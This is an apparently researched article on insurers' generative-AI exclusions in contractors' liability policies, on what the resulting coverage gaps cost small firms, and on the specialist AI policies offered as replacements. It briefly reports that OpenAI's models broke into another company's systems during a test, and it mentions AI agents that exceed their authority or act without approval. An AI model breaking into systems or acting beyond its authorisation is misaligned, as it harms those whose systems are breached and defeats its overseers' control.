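The shop's own property insurer might pay for most of the damage and then take over the shop's claim against the stucco firm. The customer may have health insurance but nothing to replace lost wages. The exclusion moves the loss from the contractor's insurer to the contractor and, once the contractor runs out of money, to the people it harmed and their insurers.

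The customer can't avoid the exclusion by suing the stucco firm's insurer. Under ISO's umbrella form, someone with a final judgment or an agreed settlement can sue the insurer for payment, but only for damages the policy covers.

But an insurer's refusal can be wrong. IRMI describes *Schmitz v. Great American* (2011), a Missouri case in which a young woman died after falling from a portable climbing wall. The CGL insurer and the umbrella insurer both refused to defend or pay, citing an exclusion for amusement devices. The insured business made an agreement under which any judgment could be collected only from its insurance, and a court awarded the woman's parents more than $4.5 million. The parents settled with the CGL insurer for $700,000. The umbrella insurer then argued that it owed nothing because the CGL insurer hadn't paid its full $1 million limit, but the Missouri Supreme Court rejected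 that argument. The parties later agreed that the exclusion applied only to rides, so it had never applied to the climbing wall.

A contractor whose policy has an AI exclusion might be able to make a similar agreement with an injured person. The agreement would protect the contractor's assets, but the injured person would have little reason to accept it unless there was a good chance the exclusion didn't apply.

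The firm could also try to recover its loss from the company behind the chatbot. Software terms commonly disclaim accuracy and cap the vendor's liability at roughly what the buyer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $30 a month could recover at most about $360. A large builder buying an estimating system might negotiate a higher cap, but a small firm using a chatbot has to accept the standard terms. The burned customer never agreed to those terms, so the cap might not apply if the customer sued the vendor directly. The customer would still have to persuade a court that the vendor was responsible for what a foreman did with the chatbot's answer.

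### Contracts and certificates

The customer would probably also sue the general contractor and the owner of the building under construction, since they are likely to have more money. Construction contracts often shift the cost of such claims to the subcontractor. The stucco firm may have promised to indemnify the others (pay what they owe because of its work) and to add them to its policy as additional insureds.

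LexisNexis' *Insuring Construction Risks Through Commercial General Liability Policies* explains that the standard CGL form excludes liability assumed under a contract, but the exceptions are so wide that indemnity promises are normally covered. CG 40 47 is a separate exclusion without those exceptions. After the fire, the firm would still have to keep its promise, which might include paying the general contractor's legal bills, but without insurance.

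Additional insured status lets the general contractor claim directly on the stucco firm's policy and ask that insurer for a defence, according to the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association (AGC, 2023). CG 40 47, as reprinted by PropertyCasualty360 (2025), excludes AI-related injury from the policy without distinguishing between the parties insured. The general contractor would therefore lose its protection against such claims too, perhaps without having seen the endorsement.

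Under ISO's umbrella form, an additional insured's cover can't be broader than its cover under the policy beneath. So if the umbrella dropped down to pay for the fire, it might cover the stucco firm but not the general contractor.

Courts go by the policy, even when the parties thought they had arranged different coverage. Katten's *Are You Really Covered as an Additional Insured* describes a 2024 New York case in which a subcontractor had agreed to insure the owner, the general contractor and others. When the subcontractor's employee sued them, the court found that only the general contractor was covered under the policy's definition of an additional insured.

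A general contractor usually checks a subcontractor's insurance by asking for a certificate, a short summary that lists the insurers, dates and limits. The certificate doesn't normally list exclusions, so a policy with CG 40 47 and one without it can have identical certificates. The general contractor needs a copy of the endorsements to find out which policy the subcontractor has.

Gallagher warns that a contractor with the exclusion could unknowingly breach its contract, and could have trouble with bids and with owners that vet contractors in advance. Whether there is a breach depends on the wording of the contract's insurance requirements. The law firm Reed Smith observes in *Navigating Additional Insured Requirements in Commercial Contracts* that people often copy these clauses from one contract to the next with little thought. Many requirements are therefore probably older than the exclusion.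 For example, the American Institute of Architects published a standard insurance exhibit in 2017 that prohibits certain exclusions, according to Faegre Drinker's *In New Contract Documents, AIA Bolsters Insurance Requirements*. A list of prohibited exclusions from 2017 is unlikely to mention generative AI, so a contractor might comply with it and still have no cover for the fire.

Public owners can have the same problem. The City of Sierra Madre, California, publishes a list of acceptable umbrella and excess endorsements, including wording that adopts the exclusions of the underlying policy. A contractor could meet that requirement with no AI cover in either layer. If a contract forbids the exclusion, the owner could sue the contractor for failing to provide the promised insurance, and a CGL policy wouldn't normally pay that claim.

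A contractor's promise of cover can also outlast its policy. ABC of Wisconsin's *How To Avoid Common Compliance Oversights In Construction Contracts* notes that owners may want additional insured cover for completed operations as well as work in progress. A contractor that promises this in 2026 can't be sure its 2028 policy will provide it, because an insurer could add the exclusion at any renewal in between.

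ISO's exclusion doesn't specify whose AI counts, so a general contractor that bans chatbots from its own office could still lose cover under its own policy because a subcontractor used one. The construction lawyer Douris (2026) recommends in *AI & Digital Tools On Construction Projects* that subcontracts repeat whatever the main contract says about AI. Banning AI might prevent some accidents, but it can't restore cover. If the stucco firm broke the ban and caused the fire, both firms' insurers might refuse to pay, and the general contractor would have a breach of contract claim against a firm with $200,000.

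### What a contractor can do

The first step is to read the list of endorsements on both the CGL policy and the umbrella, looking for CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and any other form that mentions AI. Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover through definitions, changes to the main form or questions on the application, so the list may not be enough. Big "I" advises agents to read any form they don't recognise and any familiar one with a new date. At a small firm this job usually falls to the broker. It should happen early because umbrella proposals often arrive at the last minute, when buyers tend to look only at the limit. An early review also gives the contractor time to act before the policy starts.

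The contractor can then ask the insurer to remove the exclusion, because CG 40 47 is optional and an underwriter can leave it off. Dubose and Van Houten say success depends partly on the broker's relationship with the underwriter and on how important the customer is to the insurer. A small firm is less likely to succeed, though asking takes almost no effort.

If the insurer won't remove CG 40 47, the contractor can ask to replace it with CG 40 48, which applies only to Coverage B and so wouldn't affect the fire claim. This works only if the umbrella policy has no broader exclusion.

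The contractor could also seek narrower wording or a carve-back. Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents policyholders, suggests replacing phrases such as "arising out of" with "for", so that the exclusion applies only to claims *for* negligent use of AI. The shop's claim would be for putting a heater too close to plastic sheeting, so the stucco firm would have a good argument that it was covered. A carve-back for work that a person checked would also help if the wording made clear what counts as a check, though the contractor would probably have to prove that the check took place.

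Custom wording may be hard to get from an admitted insurer, which generally has to file a form before using it and is unlikely to do that for one small customer. CG 40 48 avoids this problem if the insurer has already filed it. A surplus lines insurer has more freedom to write a carve-back, but also to write a broad exclusion.

If an insurer won't remove the exclusion, the contractor may find another that doesn't use it. The contractor needs the full list of endorsements with each quote, since two policies with the same limits and nearly the same price could differ by more than $1 million in what they pay for the fire. Switching may also help with old jobs, because a CGL policy covers harm that happens during its own period. A new policy without the exclusion could cover harm caused by a wall that the firm built with a chatbot's help in 2024, unless the new insurer excludes earlier work.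 The benefit may last only a year, because the new insurer can add an exclusion at the next renewal.

Records of AI use can help or hurt a contractor's case for coverage. Gallagher suggests identifying which tools the company uses, including AI inside other vendors' software, and setting rules for human review. Douris adds version control and document retention. The stucco firm's records could defeat the exclusion if they show that the foreman took the distance from the heater's manual, but they give the insurer the evidence it needs if they show that he took it from the chatbot.

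Keeping records is still worthwhile if it makes people check. This fire would not have happened under a rule that every measurement affecting fire safety or structural strength must come from the manufacturer's instructions or an engineer. Newer AI tools make some checks quicker by linking to their sources, as Roberts told Dodge. But no contractor can check everything that its architects, suppliers and subcontractors do with AI, so some risk remains.

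After an accident, the contractor should notify both insurers promptly, even if it expects the CGL insurer to refuse. ISO's umbrella form requires notice as soon as practicable of any accident that may lead to a claim, and late notice could give the umbrella insurer a separate reason not to pay. If an insurer refuses, Dubose and Van Houten advise examining the decision closely, especially when it rests on a new exclusion that courts haven't tested. The stucco firm might pay a lawyer $20,000 to challenge a refusal that would otherwise cost it $1.55 million.

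## Why are insurers excluding generative AI?

Insurers don't yet know what to charge for covering generative AI. They set a price by estimating how often customers will make claims and how much a typical claim will cost, then adding their expenses and a margin. They have decades of records on workers who fall off ladders, but almost none on damage caused by a chatbot's advice, such as a collapsed wall.

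In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded that CGL insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to Carrier Management. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. The association found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers collected little information about their customers' use of AI, according to CSIS. Insurers could collect some of this information by asking about AI use on their application forms.

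In 1982, the actuary Baruch Berliner published nine criteria for whether a risk is insurable, which are now the industry's standard checklist. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that three of them are the hardest for generative AI to meet: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what the customer knows and what the insurer knows. The knowledge gap is a problem because the firms with the riskiest AI habits have the most reason to buy cover, and any firm may get careless once it is insured.

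To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. The average of those two numbers is of little use to an insurer. But the cost of a contractor's accidents doesn't vary like that. If a wall crushes a car, the repair costs the same whether the contractor got the spacing of the fixings from a chatbot or a manual. The CGL insurer's problem is that it doesn't know how often such accidents will happen.

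The right premium also depends on whether AI's mistakes replace human ones or add to them. Suppose measuring mistakes cause ten accidents a year among an insurer's contractors, who then all switch to chatbots for measurements. If the chatbots also cause ten, the old premiums are still about right. If they cause 15, the premiums are too low, and if they cause five, too high. Nobody has published the data to show which is happening. An insurer that excludes AI doesn't need to know, and if it leaves its premiums unchanged, it collects money for accidents it no longer covers.

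### What Verisk, AIG and Chubb say

Verisk wrote its forms because insurers asked for them, Big "I" reported. Verisk's Joe Lam told Carrier Management that insurers appreciated the extra flexibility because the technology creates exposures nobody had contemplated. He also argued that exclusions keep insurance available, because an insurer has to understand what it is accepting in exchange for the premium and without exclusions might "just walk away from the risk".

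If Lam is right, the stucco firm is better off with CG 40 47 than with no policy. That could be true of a company whose main product is AI, but it is harder to believe of a stucco firm, because insurers kept selling ordinary CGL policies without the exclusion for about three years after ChatGPT appeared.

According to CSIS, ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026, that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test.

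AIG told Illinois regulators that it was seeking an exclusion because it expected claims to increase and wanted the exclusion ready if they did, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*.

*Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, expressed a similar view on an earnings call in October 2026. He called AI liability a "growing and emerging exposure" that casualty underwriters had not so far taken into account. He expected the industry to end up with a mix of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI liability cover, with prices that vary by customer. He also imagined certification standards for managing AI, which would help underwriters decide whom to insure. He thought insurers had "a pretty good template to follow" from handling other emerging liabilities over the past 50 years.

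Exclusions are only one part of Greenberg's plan, which also includes certification standards. Chubb had filed its exclusions by April, but the standards were still only an idea in October. A contractor whose policy renews after the exclusions take effect but before the standards exist gets only the exclusion.

### Lawsuits filed and claims paid

The most quoted evidence for the insurers' worry is a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI from 2021 to 2025. The figure comes from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, and appeared in a report from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence says it is based on just over 700 lawsuits from 2020 through 2025. If both figures describe the same running total, that total started at about 65 lawsuits, so the percentage is large partly because the base was small.

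Wolfe Research, a financial research firm, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140%. That is more than Testudo counted in six years, so the two must define an AI lawsuit differently, but they agree that the number is rising fast.

Few of these cases resemble a building accident. In Testudo's data, patent infringement accounts for 11.9% of cases, copyright infringement for 11.2% and "personal injury" for 10.2%. "Personal injury" here means privacy violations and misuse of personal data, not physical injury. According to CSIS, only specialist policies cover patent infringement, so the largest category would normally cost a CGL insurer nothing. Some lawsuits do concern deaths, such as the one brought by the parents of a 16-year-old after his suicide, but they sued OpenAI, the AI's developer. One contractor does appear among the cases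 that insurers cite, but as the plaintiff. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated summary.

A lawsuit also doesn't necessarily cause an insurer a loss, because the defendant may win, have no policy that applies, or pay with its own money. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS, so the largest payment in the debate is little evidence of what insurers have lost.

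There is little evidence of actual claims. When insurers were first introducing the exclusions, the investment research firm Evercore ISI said there didn't appear to be any insurance claims from bad language model outputs, as Reinsurance News reported. In October 2026, John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, still described "very limited claim activity to date", according to Saini.

A survey by the broker Gallagher seems to point the other way, but it doesn't measure the share of clients affected. One in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and just over half of those losses were covered, according to Carrier Management. If 100 brokers have 200 different clients each, and 20 of the brokers each know of one affected client, that is 20 of the 20,000 clients, or 0.1%. "AI-related" could also include fraud with a faked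 video, which has nothing to do with a CGL policy.

None of these sources describes a CGL insurer paying for an injury caused by a contractor's use of AI, but that doesn't prove there have been no such payments. An insurer whose policy didn't mention AI had no reason to ask where a measurement came from, so it would probably have recorded a wall collapse without noting that AI was involved. Completed operations claims also take years to arrive. Insurers are responding to losses they expect, and the claims record is too incomplete to show whether they are right.

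### A thousand losses at once

Kevin Kalinich, who works on AI risk at the broker Aon, thinks the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misbehaving AI agent. He thinks it couldn't absorb a single upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

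Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 contractors, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI-related accident that costs $100,000. On average the insurer has ten accidents a year and pays $1 million. Here are three ways in which the accidents could happen:

| How the accidents happen | Average annual cost | Cost in a typical year | Cost in a bad year (about a 1% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contractor's accident is independent | $1 million | About $1 million | About $1.8 million |
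| All 1,000 share one cause, which has a 1% chance of happening | $1 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Most are independent, but a shared flaw with a 1% chance hits 50 contractors | $1 million | About $950,000 | About $6 million |

The average is the same in every row, so an insurer that looked only at averages would charge the same price in each case. Say it charges each contractor $1,500 and collects $1.5 million a year. If accidents are independent, it pays out $300,000 more than it collects in a bad year. If they all have a single shared cause, it profits for decades and then loses almost 67 years' worth of premiums at once.

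Insuring more customers helps only when their losses are independent. With 2,000 independent contractors, the average yearly loss doubles to $2 million, but the loss in a bad year rises to only about $3.1 million, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If all 2,000 losses share one cause, the loss in a bad year doubles to $200 million.

Many companies rely on the same few AI models, so the scenario in the second row is plausible. CSIS compares the danger to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty piece of ordinary software disrupted organisations worldwide. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries, and that these losses are hard to model with existing methods.

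*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the largest figure, around $100 billion in direct losses that a severe event could cause, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The figure describes a scenario and is not a forecast. The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and critics point out that AIUC gains if the market for specialist AI cover grows.

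### Does that justify excluding one contractor's accident?

A shared model could ruin a CGL insurer only if it gave many contractors the same dangerous answer, their crews built from it without noticing the mistake, and the walls hurt someone or damaged something in the same year. But chatbots give different answers to different questions, and walls with too few fixings don't all collapse in the same storm.

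An AI service outage is a better example of a loss that affects everyone at once. But outages mostly cause delay and lost income, which a CGL policy doesn't cover unless someone suffers injury or damage.

The most plausible shared failure for contractors is probably a bad update to a popular estimating program. If the update dropped a third of the fixings from every takeoff for a month, some crews would notice the shortage, and some walls would stand anyway. The other walls would collapse at different times over several years, so the losses would be spread across several years' policies. That looks more like the third row of the table than the second. A $6 million year is bad, but an insurer can prepare for it by charging more and holding more capital.

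The shared-model argument is a good reason for an insurer to limit its *total* exposure to any one model. But CG 40 47 also excludes isolated claims, such as one that arises when a foreman gets a bad answer about propane heaters, and the argument is a poor reason to refuse those.

Insurers can write narrower exclusions. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks while excluding "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients. If the stucco firm's CGL policy had similar wording, the firm would still be covered for the heater fire and would lose that cover only if the same flaw caused fires across the country.

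Under that solution, a contractor's cover would depend on how many other walls fell for the same reason, and when the first wall falls, nobody knows whether it is the only one or the first of 500. Lawyers would also fight over what "widespread" means. An insurer could instead limit how many of its customers use the same model, but according to CSIS, insurers can't currently see which models their customers use. CG 40 47 is at least cheap to administer, which may matter most to a small insurer with no AI specialists.

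### One more cause of loss

Doyle warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion, and Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, gave the reasoning on the same call. He said that much AI risk is only an evolution of an existing risk and that it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways", so excluding it would lead to disputes and gaps in cover. Studer put risks that expose flaws in existing insurance products in a separate category, and allowed that some AI risks may be entirely new.

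Marsh arranges insurance for businesses and wants its clients to be covered, so its position is unsurprising. Doyle said Marsh wasn't trying to "poke insurers" and wanted to better understand how AI risks add up. That accumulation of risk is the insurers' strongest argument.

Levine, Pappas and Zullo, lawyers for policyholders, called AI "just another cause of loss" and want a commercial general liability (CGL) policy to treat a chatbot's mistake like a foreman's. Courts seem to take a similar approach to liability. When AI causes injury or property damage, they generally ask whether the business took reasonable care, according to a report by the broker WTW described in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*.

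Chubb gave the lawyers some support when it introduced its 2026 cyber claims report, describing AI as a "multiplier across existing perils" that doesn't create entirely new categories of claim. This is consistent with Greenberg's remarks, because a familiar kind of accident can still become more frequent than the insurer assumed when it set the premium. If AI doubled the number of collapsed walls, premiums based on the old number would be too low, even for an insurer that had covered collapsed walls for a century.

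But when a familiar kind of accident becomes more frequent, insurers usually raise the price. They already charge roofers more than painters. The policyholders' side has the better argument for injury and property damage on a building site. Its argument is weaker for the kinds of loss that are common in the lawsuit data, such as a chatbot defaming thousands of people, because AI lets a business do that harm on a scale it couldn't before.

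### Can insurers make the use of AI safer?

Some critics of the exclusions worry less about unpaid claims than about insurers losing influence over how customers manage risk. An insurer that covers a risk has a reason to reduce it. It can refuse careless customers, require precautions and charge less to firms that take them. Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that insurance "incentivizes behavioral changes", in testimony titled *Guardrails and Growth*. CSIS points out that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes model safety codes, and that car insurers pay for crash tests. CSIS accuses today's insurers of "regulating by withdrawal", because they exclude AI without telling customers how to get coverage.

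Insurance can also make people *less* careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. In a framework for working out which effect wins, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, first asks what makes firms too careless without insurance, and then whether insurers are able to correct it. (Trout works for AIUC, though the company didn't fund the research.)

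One cause of carelessness that Trout lists fits small contractors well. A firm with $350,000 can't lose more than that, so it has too little reason to spend money preventing a $1.4 million fire. An insurer that would have to pay the whole amount has a much better reason to prevent it. An exclusion leaves decisions about prevention to the firm, which has less to lose and may not know the exclusion exists.

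However, Trout thinks insurers can do much less to improve safety when the risks are small, and that they do the most good with catastrophes. For a small firm, an inspection can cost the insurer more than it saves. In the example of 1,000 contractors, each one's AI accidents cost the insurer an average of $1,000 a year. If an inspection costs $600 and halves the risk, the insurer spends $600 to save $500.

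Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that insurers would make AI safer even if they covered it. They say most cyber insurers set prices by crude measures such as a firm's size and industry, and they expect AI coverage to be priced the same way. Customers whose premiums don't depend on their precautions have no financial reason to take any. Better pricing would require loss data, which is scarce and soon out of date, and technical experts, whom most insurers don't have. An insurer that pays for these may lose business to one that doesn't. Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to require audits and incident reports instead.

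Testudo's sales pitch fits their prediction fairly well. Its co-founder told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" such as the customer's model provider and type of business, and Big "I" reports that Testudo's policy won't involve invasive, time-consuming audits. Testudo does track lawsuits and tries to help clients lower their risk, but it can't find out in an hour whether, for example, a customer's foreman checks his measurements.

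However, insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it, but say insurers struggle to verify that customers have set it up properly.

Insurers can't simply reuse their cyber questionnaires for AI, because a strong password doesn't stop a chatbot from giving a wrong answer. Hinton reports that Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that standard cyber precautions would not have prevented or reduced the harm in 329 of them, or 92%.

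Schwarcz and Wolff are mainly concerned with whether AI systems themselves are safe, which is hard even for the systems' developers to judge. A building contractor may be an easier case, because the stucco firm's insurer doesn't need to understand the model. It could ask the firm to take every safety-critical measurement from the manufacturer's instructions or an engineer, and offer a discount for keeping a signed record. Some firms would sign without checking, just as some companies overstate their cybersecurity, but asking takes little effort.

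CG 40 47 gives a contractor no such reason to check, because it has no exception for work that someone checked. It could also discourage a good use of AI. Suppose the stucco firm works out its own spacing and then asks a chatbot to look for mistakes. The chatbot catches nine errors in ten and occasionally introduces a new one. The firm would have fewer accidents, but its insurer might refuse to pay for one that still happened.

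## Is there insurance to replace what is excluded?

A contractor can buy insurance for generative AI mistakes, and the sellers of at least one policy give a building accident as an example of what it covers. Trades Coverage found no product that was at once admitted (sold by a state-licensed insurer on regulated terms), standalone (a policy of its own) and for contractors, but this doesn't rule out policies that meet only some of those conditions.

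Insurance Business reported the same finding less precisely. The subheading of its August article omits "standalone", and Rosanes writes in the article that a follow-on market for contractors "does not yet exist". The subheading may be wrong because of an add-on product from the insurer HSB. Rosanes's statement leaves out the surplus lines market, where insurers already sell AI cover. Trades Coverage's filing data could hardly have shown those policies.

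### HSB's add-on

In March 2026, Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), a specialty insurer owned by the German reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the same kinds of harm that CG 40 47 excludes. HSB presents it on its product page as an answer to the ISO exclusions.

One of HSB's examples is close to a contractor's work. An employee of an appliance retailer asks a chatbot how to install a dishwasher, follows the instructions and causes a leak that does extensive water damage. A claim over the stucco firm's wrongly spaced fixings would be of the same kind. Another example, a cleaning robot that runs into a customer, suggests that the cover extends beyond generative AI.

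HSB doesn't sell the cover directly to businesses. Partner insurers add it to their own policies once regulators approve. Because it isn't standalone, Trades Coverage's finding could be right even if every state has approved the cover. To get it, a contractor needs a policy from an insurer that offers the add-on, which could mean moving its whole liability policy to another insurer.

It is unclear where the cover is available. Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, lists it as available in "All U.S. states", but HSB announced the cover subject to regulators' approval and didn't name any state that had approved it. "All U.S. states" may describe where HSB plans to offer the cover. HSB hasn't named its partners or given a price in the announcement or on the product page. A broker could ask the contractor's current insurer about the cover, or search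 the public filings in the contractor's state for the policy form.

HSB also does not specify whether contractors qualify. According to Jones, partner insurers keep full underwriting authority for limits up to $100,000, so they would normally decide whether to accept a roofer. The product is aimed at businesses that use AI in functions such as marketing, social media and sales. That description does not rule out contractors, although HSB seems to have had shops and offices in mind.

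HSB might agree to a limit above $100,000, but $100,000 would cover little of the cost of a serious accident. Suppose the stucco firm has AI exclusions on both its CGL policy and its umbrella, and the heater fire costs $1.4 million in claims and $150,000 in defence costs. HSB covers defence costs too, so the firm would still owe $1.45 million if they count toward the $100,000 limit, or $1.3 million if HSB pays them on top of it.

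A small limit is still useful for small claims, such as a dented car or a flooded kitchen. But an insurer could attach CG 40 47 and HSB's cover to the same renewal, cutting a contractor's AI cover from $1 million to $100,000. A contractor who noticed only the words "AI liability" on the new policy might think its cover had increased.

The two forms also differ on whose use of AI matters. HSB describes injury and damage due to "the insured's use of AI", whereas ISO's exclusion doesn't specify a user. If the architect's chatbot got the spacing wrong, the stucco firm could lose its CGL cover and not be covered by HSB either.

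### Specialist policies from Lloyd's

Testudo, whose founder predicted that nearly all insurers would adopt the exclusions, sells the closest thing to a full replacement for the excluded coverage. It is a Lloyd's coverholder, which means it can issue policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. It had launched its policy by February 2026, according to S&P Global.

According to Big "I", the standalone policy pays for injury or damage to others that results from "reliance on, or interaction with" AI outputs. It also covers defamation, intellectual property claims, leaks of protected information and, unlike a typical CGL policy, purely financial losses that AI errors cause to others.

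Contractors appear to be eligible for the generative AI liability policy that the broker Founder Shield distributes. The policy is for US companies with revenue of up to $10 billion that use generative AI in their work, and it excludes companies that sell AI products. Founder Shield's page *Generative AI Liability Insurance* describes a construction firm whose AI scheduling tool approves a heavy lift onto concrete that hasn't cured. The slab cracks and destroys someone else's property below. Founder Shield warns that the risk of physical harm in construction will affect the price, but gives no figures.

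Testudo's policy is therefore standalone and open to contractors, but it is a surplus lines policy, with no guaranty fund behind it.

After an accident, the policy's limit and its treatment of legal fees matter more. Legal fees count against the limit, whereas the standard CGL form pays them on top of it. With a $1 million Testudo policy, the heater fire's $150,000 in legal fees would leave $850,000 for claims of $1.4 million, and the firm would owe $550,000. A $2 million limit would cover everything. Atrium, one of the insurers behind the product, says the maximum is $9.25 million per customer, so the firm could buy enough cover if it could afford the premium.

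The policy is also "claims-made-and-reported". Unlike an ordinary CGL policy, it pays only if the firm receives the claim and reports it while the policy is in effect. If the fire happens in December 2027 and the shop first makes a claim in March 2028, a firm that let its policy lapse in January could have no cover, unless it had bought extra time to report claims.

This is a problem for completed operations, because to stay covered for a wall it builds in 2026, the firm would have to keep renewing for as long as the wall might hurt someone, at whatever price the insurer charged each year. Claims-made policies also commonly exclude events before a set date, so a contractor should check whether a new policy covers past work.

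Armilla, another Lloyd's coverholder, has sold a standalone AI policy since April 2025. FFNews' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) reports that the policy's limits now go up to $25 million per organisation. The policy pays for claims from a model's errors, its harmful outputs and the mistakes of AI agents. It also lists cover for damage to other people's property. It doesn't list bodily injury separately, but it now includes "traditional General Liability coverages", which would normally cover bodily injury.

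Armilla promises that its policy responds before traditional ones, which could spare a customer the wait while a CGL insurer decides whether to refuse the claim. But each policy comes with an independent certification of the customer's AI system, which makes sense for a bank with its own chatbot but very little sense for a foreman who uses ChatGPT on his phone. FFNews's list of Armilla's priority sectors includes financial services, healthcare and retail, but not construction.

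Munich Re also sells AI cover under its own name, separately from HSB. Its aiSure product pays when an AI model performs below an agreed standard. That could help a company that sells a crack-detecting camera, but it isn't general cover for injuries caused by a contractor's mistake.

AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, also works mainly with developers. According to Fortune (2025), it audits an agent by trying to make it fail, then charges according to how safe the agent appears; its policies can cover both the vendor and the vendor's customers. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes one such vendor, a platform for coding agents. If the makers of estimating software bought similar cover, a contractor's customers would have a better-funded company to sue. The contractor might gain little, since the software's terms could still cap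 what the vendor owes it.

### Products announced since August

Insurers and start-ups announced several more AI products between September and November 2026, most of them unrelated to building accidents. The insurer Beazley added two endorsements, one for the cost of voluntarily shutting down an AI system and one for regulatory penalties (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). CFC, a specialist insurance firm, included AI cover in its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*), which might help if a brochure contains a copied picture.

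Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, monitors its clients' AI agents, blocks decisions that break the client's rules and insures the remaining risk. Its clients are banks, insurers and other regulated companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026).

Cowbell's new policy is the most relevant to contractors. In November, the company, best known for cyber insurance, announced a standalone AI liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses. It goes on sale on January 1, 2027, and may cover bodily injury or property damage that results from relying on AI output, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

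An "AI Incident" triggers payment. The term includes cases where an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, or produces "inaccurate or unsafe outputs". A chatbot that tells a foreman to put a propane heater too close to plastic sheeting has surely produced an unsafe output.

Still, Cowbell designed the policy for businesses that let AI agents act on their behalf, and a stucco firm that only asks a chatbot questions may not qualify. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes claim scenarios involving an agent that pays cancelled orders, one that gets stuck in a loop while quoting prices, and one that files tax returns with outdated rates. None involves physical harm. Cowbell also assesses how a business monitors its AI tools and what authority it gives them, criteria that don't fit a firm whose only AI is an app on the foreman's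 phone. The announcement gives no coverage limits or prices.

Bacudo reports that Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis through wholesale brokers, who deal with other brokers rather than directly with businesses. The August finding therefore still appears to hold in early December 2026. None of the publicly launched products is a standalone policy from an admitted insurer, but an insurer could have won approval for one without announcing it, so it is worth asking a broker to check.

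The reason is that an admitted insurer generally has to file its rates as well as its forms, and it is hard to justify a rate without loss data. A surplus lines insurer can guess at a price and raise it the next year if it was too low. *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026) reports a similar view from Justin Camara, the head of CFC's US business, who thinks AI and the limits of state regulation are pushing more risk into surplus lines. HSB's low limits may be one way around the lack of loss data, because getting the price somewhat wrong does less harm when the insurer can lose only $100,000 on a claim.

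### Cyber and errors and omissions policies

A contractor may already have a cyber policy, which typically pays for losses from hacking and data leaks and for getting computers working again. In *AI Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, Maschke, Nelson and Simek found that cyber insurers were fairly relaxed about AI and that some were adding endorsements to confirm that they covered AI-related incidents. Jones Day thinks a cyber policy may also cover some privacy claims and lost income when an AI system fails.

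Neither helps much when a wall falls on a car. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and damage to physical property because insurers expect the CGL policy to cover those losses. This keeps two insurers from covering the same accident, and it worked for AI as long as CGL policies didn't mention AI. If an insurer adds CG 40 47 to the CGL policy, the cyber policy still excludes those losses, so neither policy pays.

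A bigger cyber policy doesn't necessarily solve this. Cowbell also sells Prime One, a non-admitted cyber policy that explicitly covers AI, with limits of up to $10 million. It is for organisations with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion, which rules out nearly every stucco firm, and its AI cover is part of a product for digital risks.

Errors and omissions policies vary more. Those for technology companies usually don't cover injury and physical damage, for the same reason as cyber policies, but those for architects, engineers and contractors that do design work often do, because CGL policies commonly exclude professional services. If a design-build contractor's engineer relied on a chatbot's calculation and the structure collapsed, the contractor might therefore have cover, as long as its errors and omissions policy has no AI exclusion of its own.

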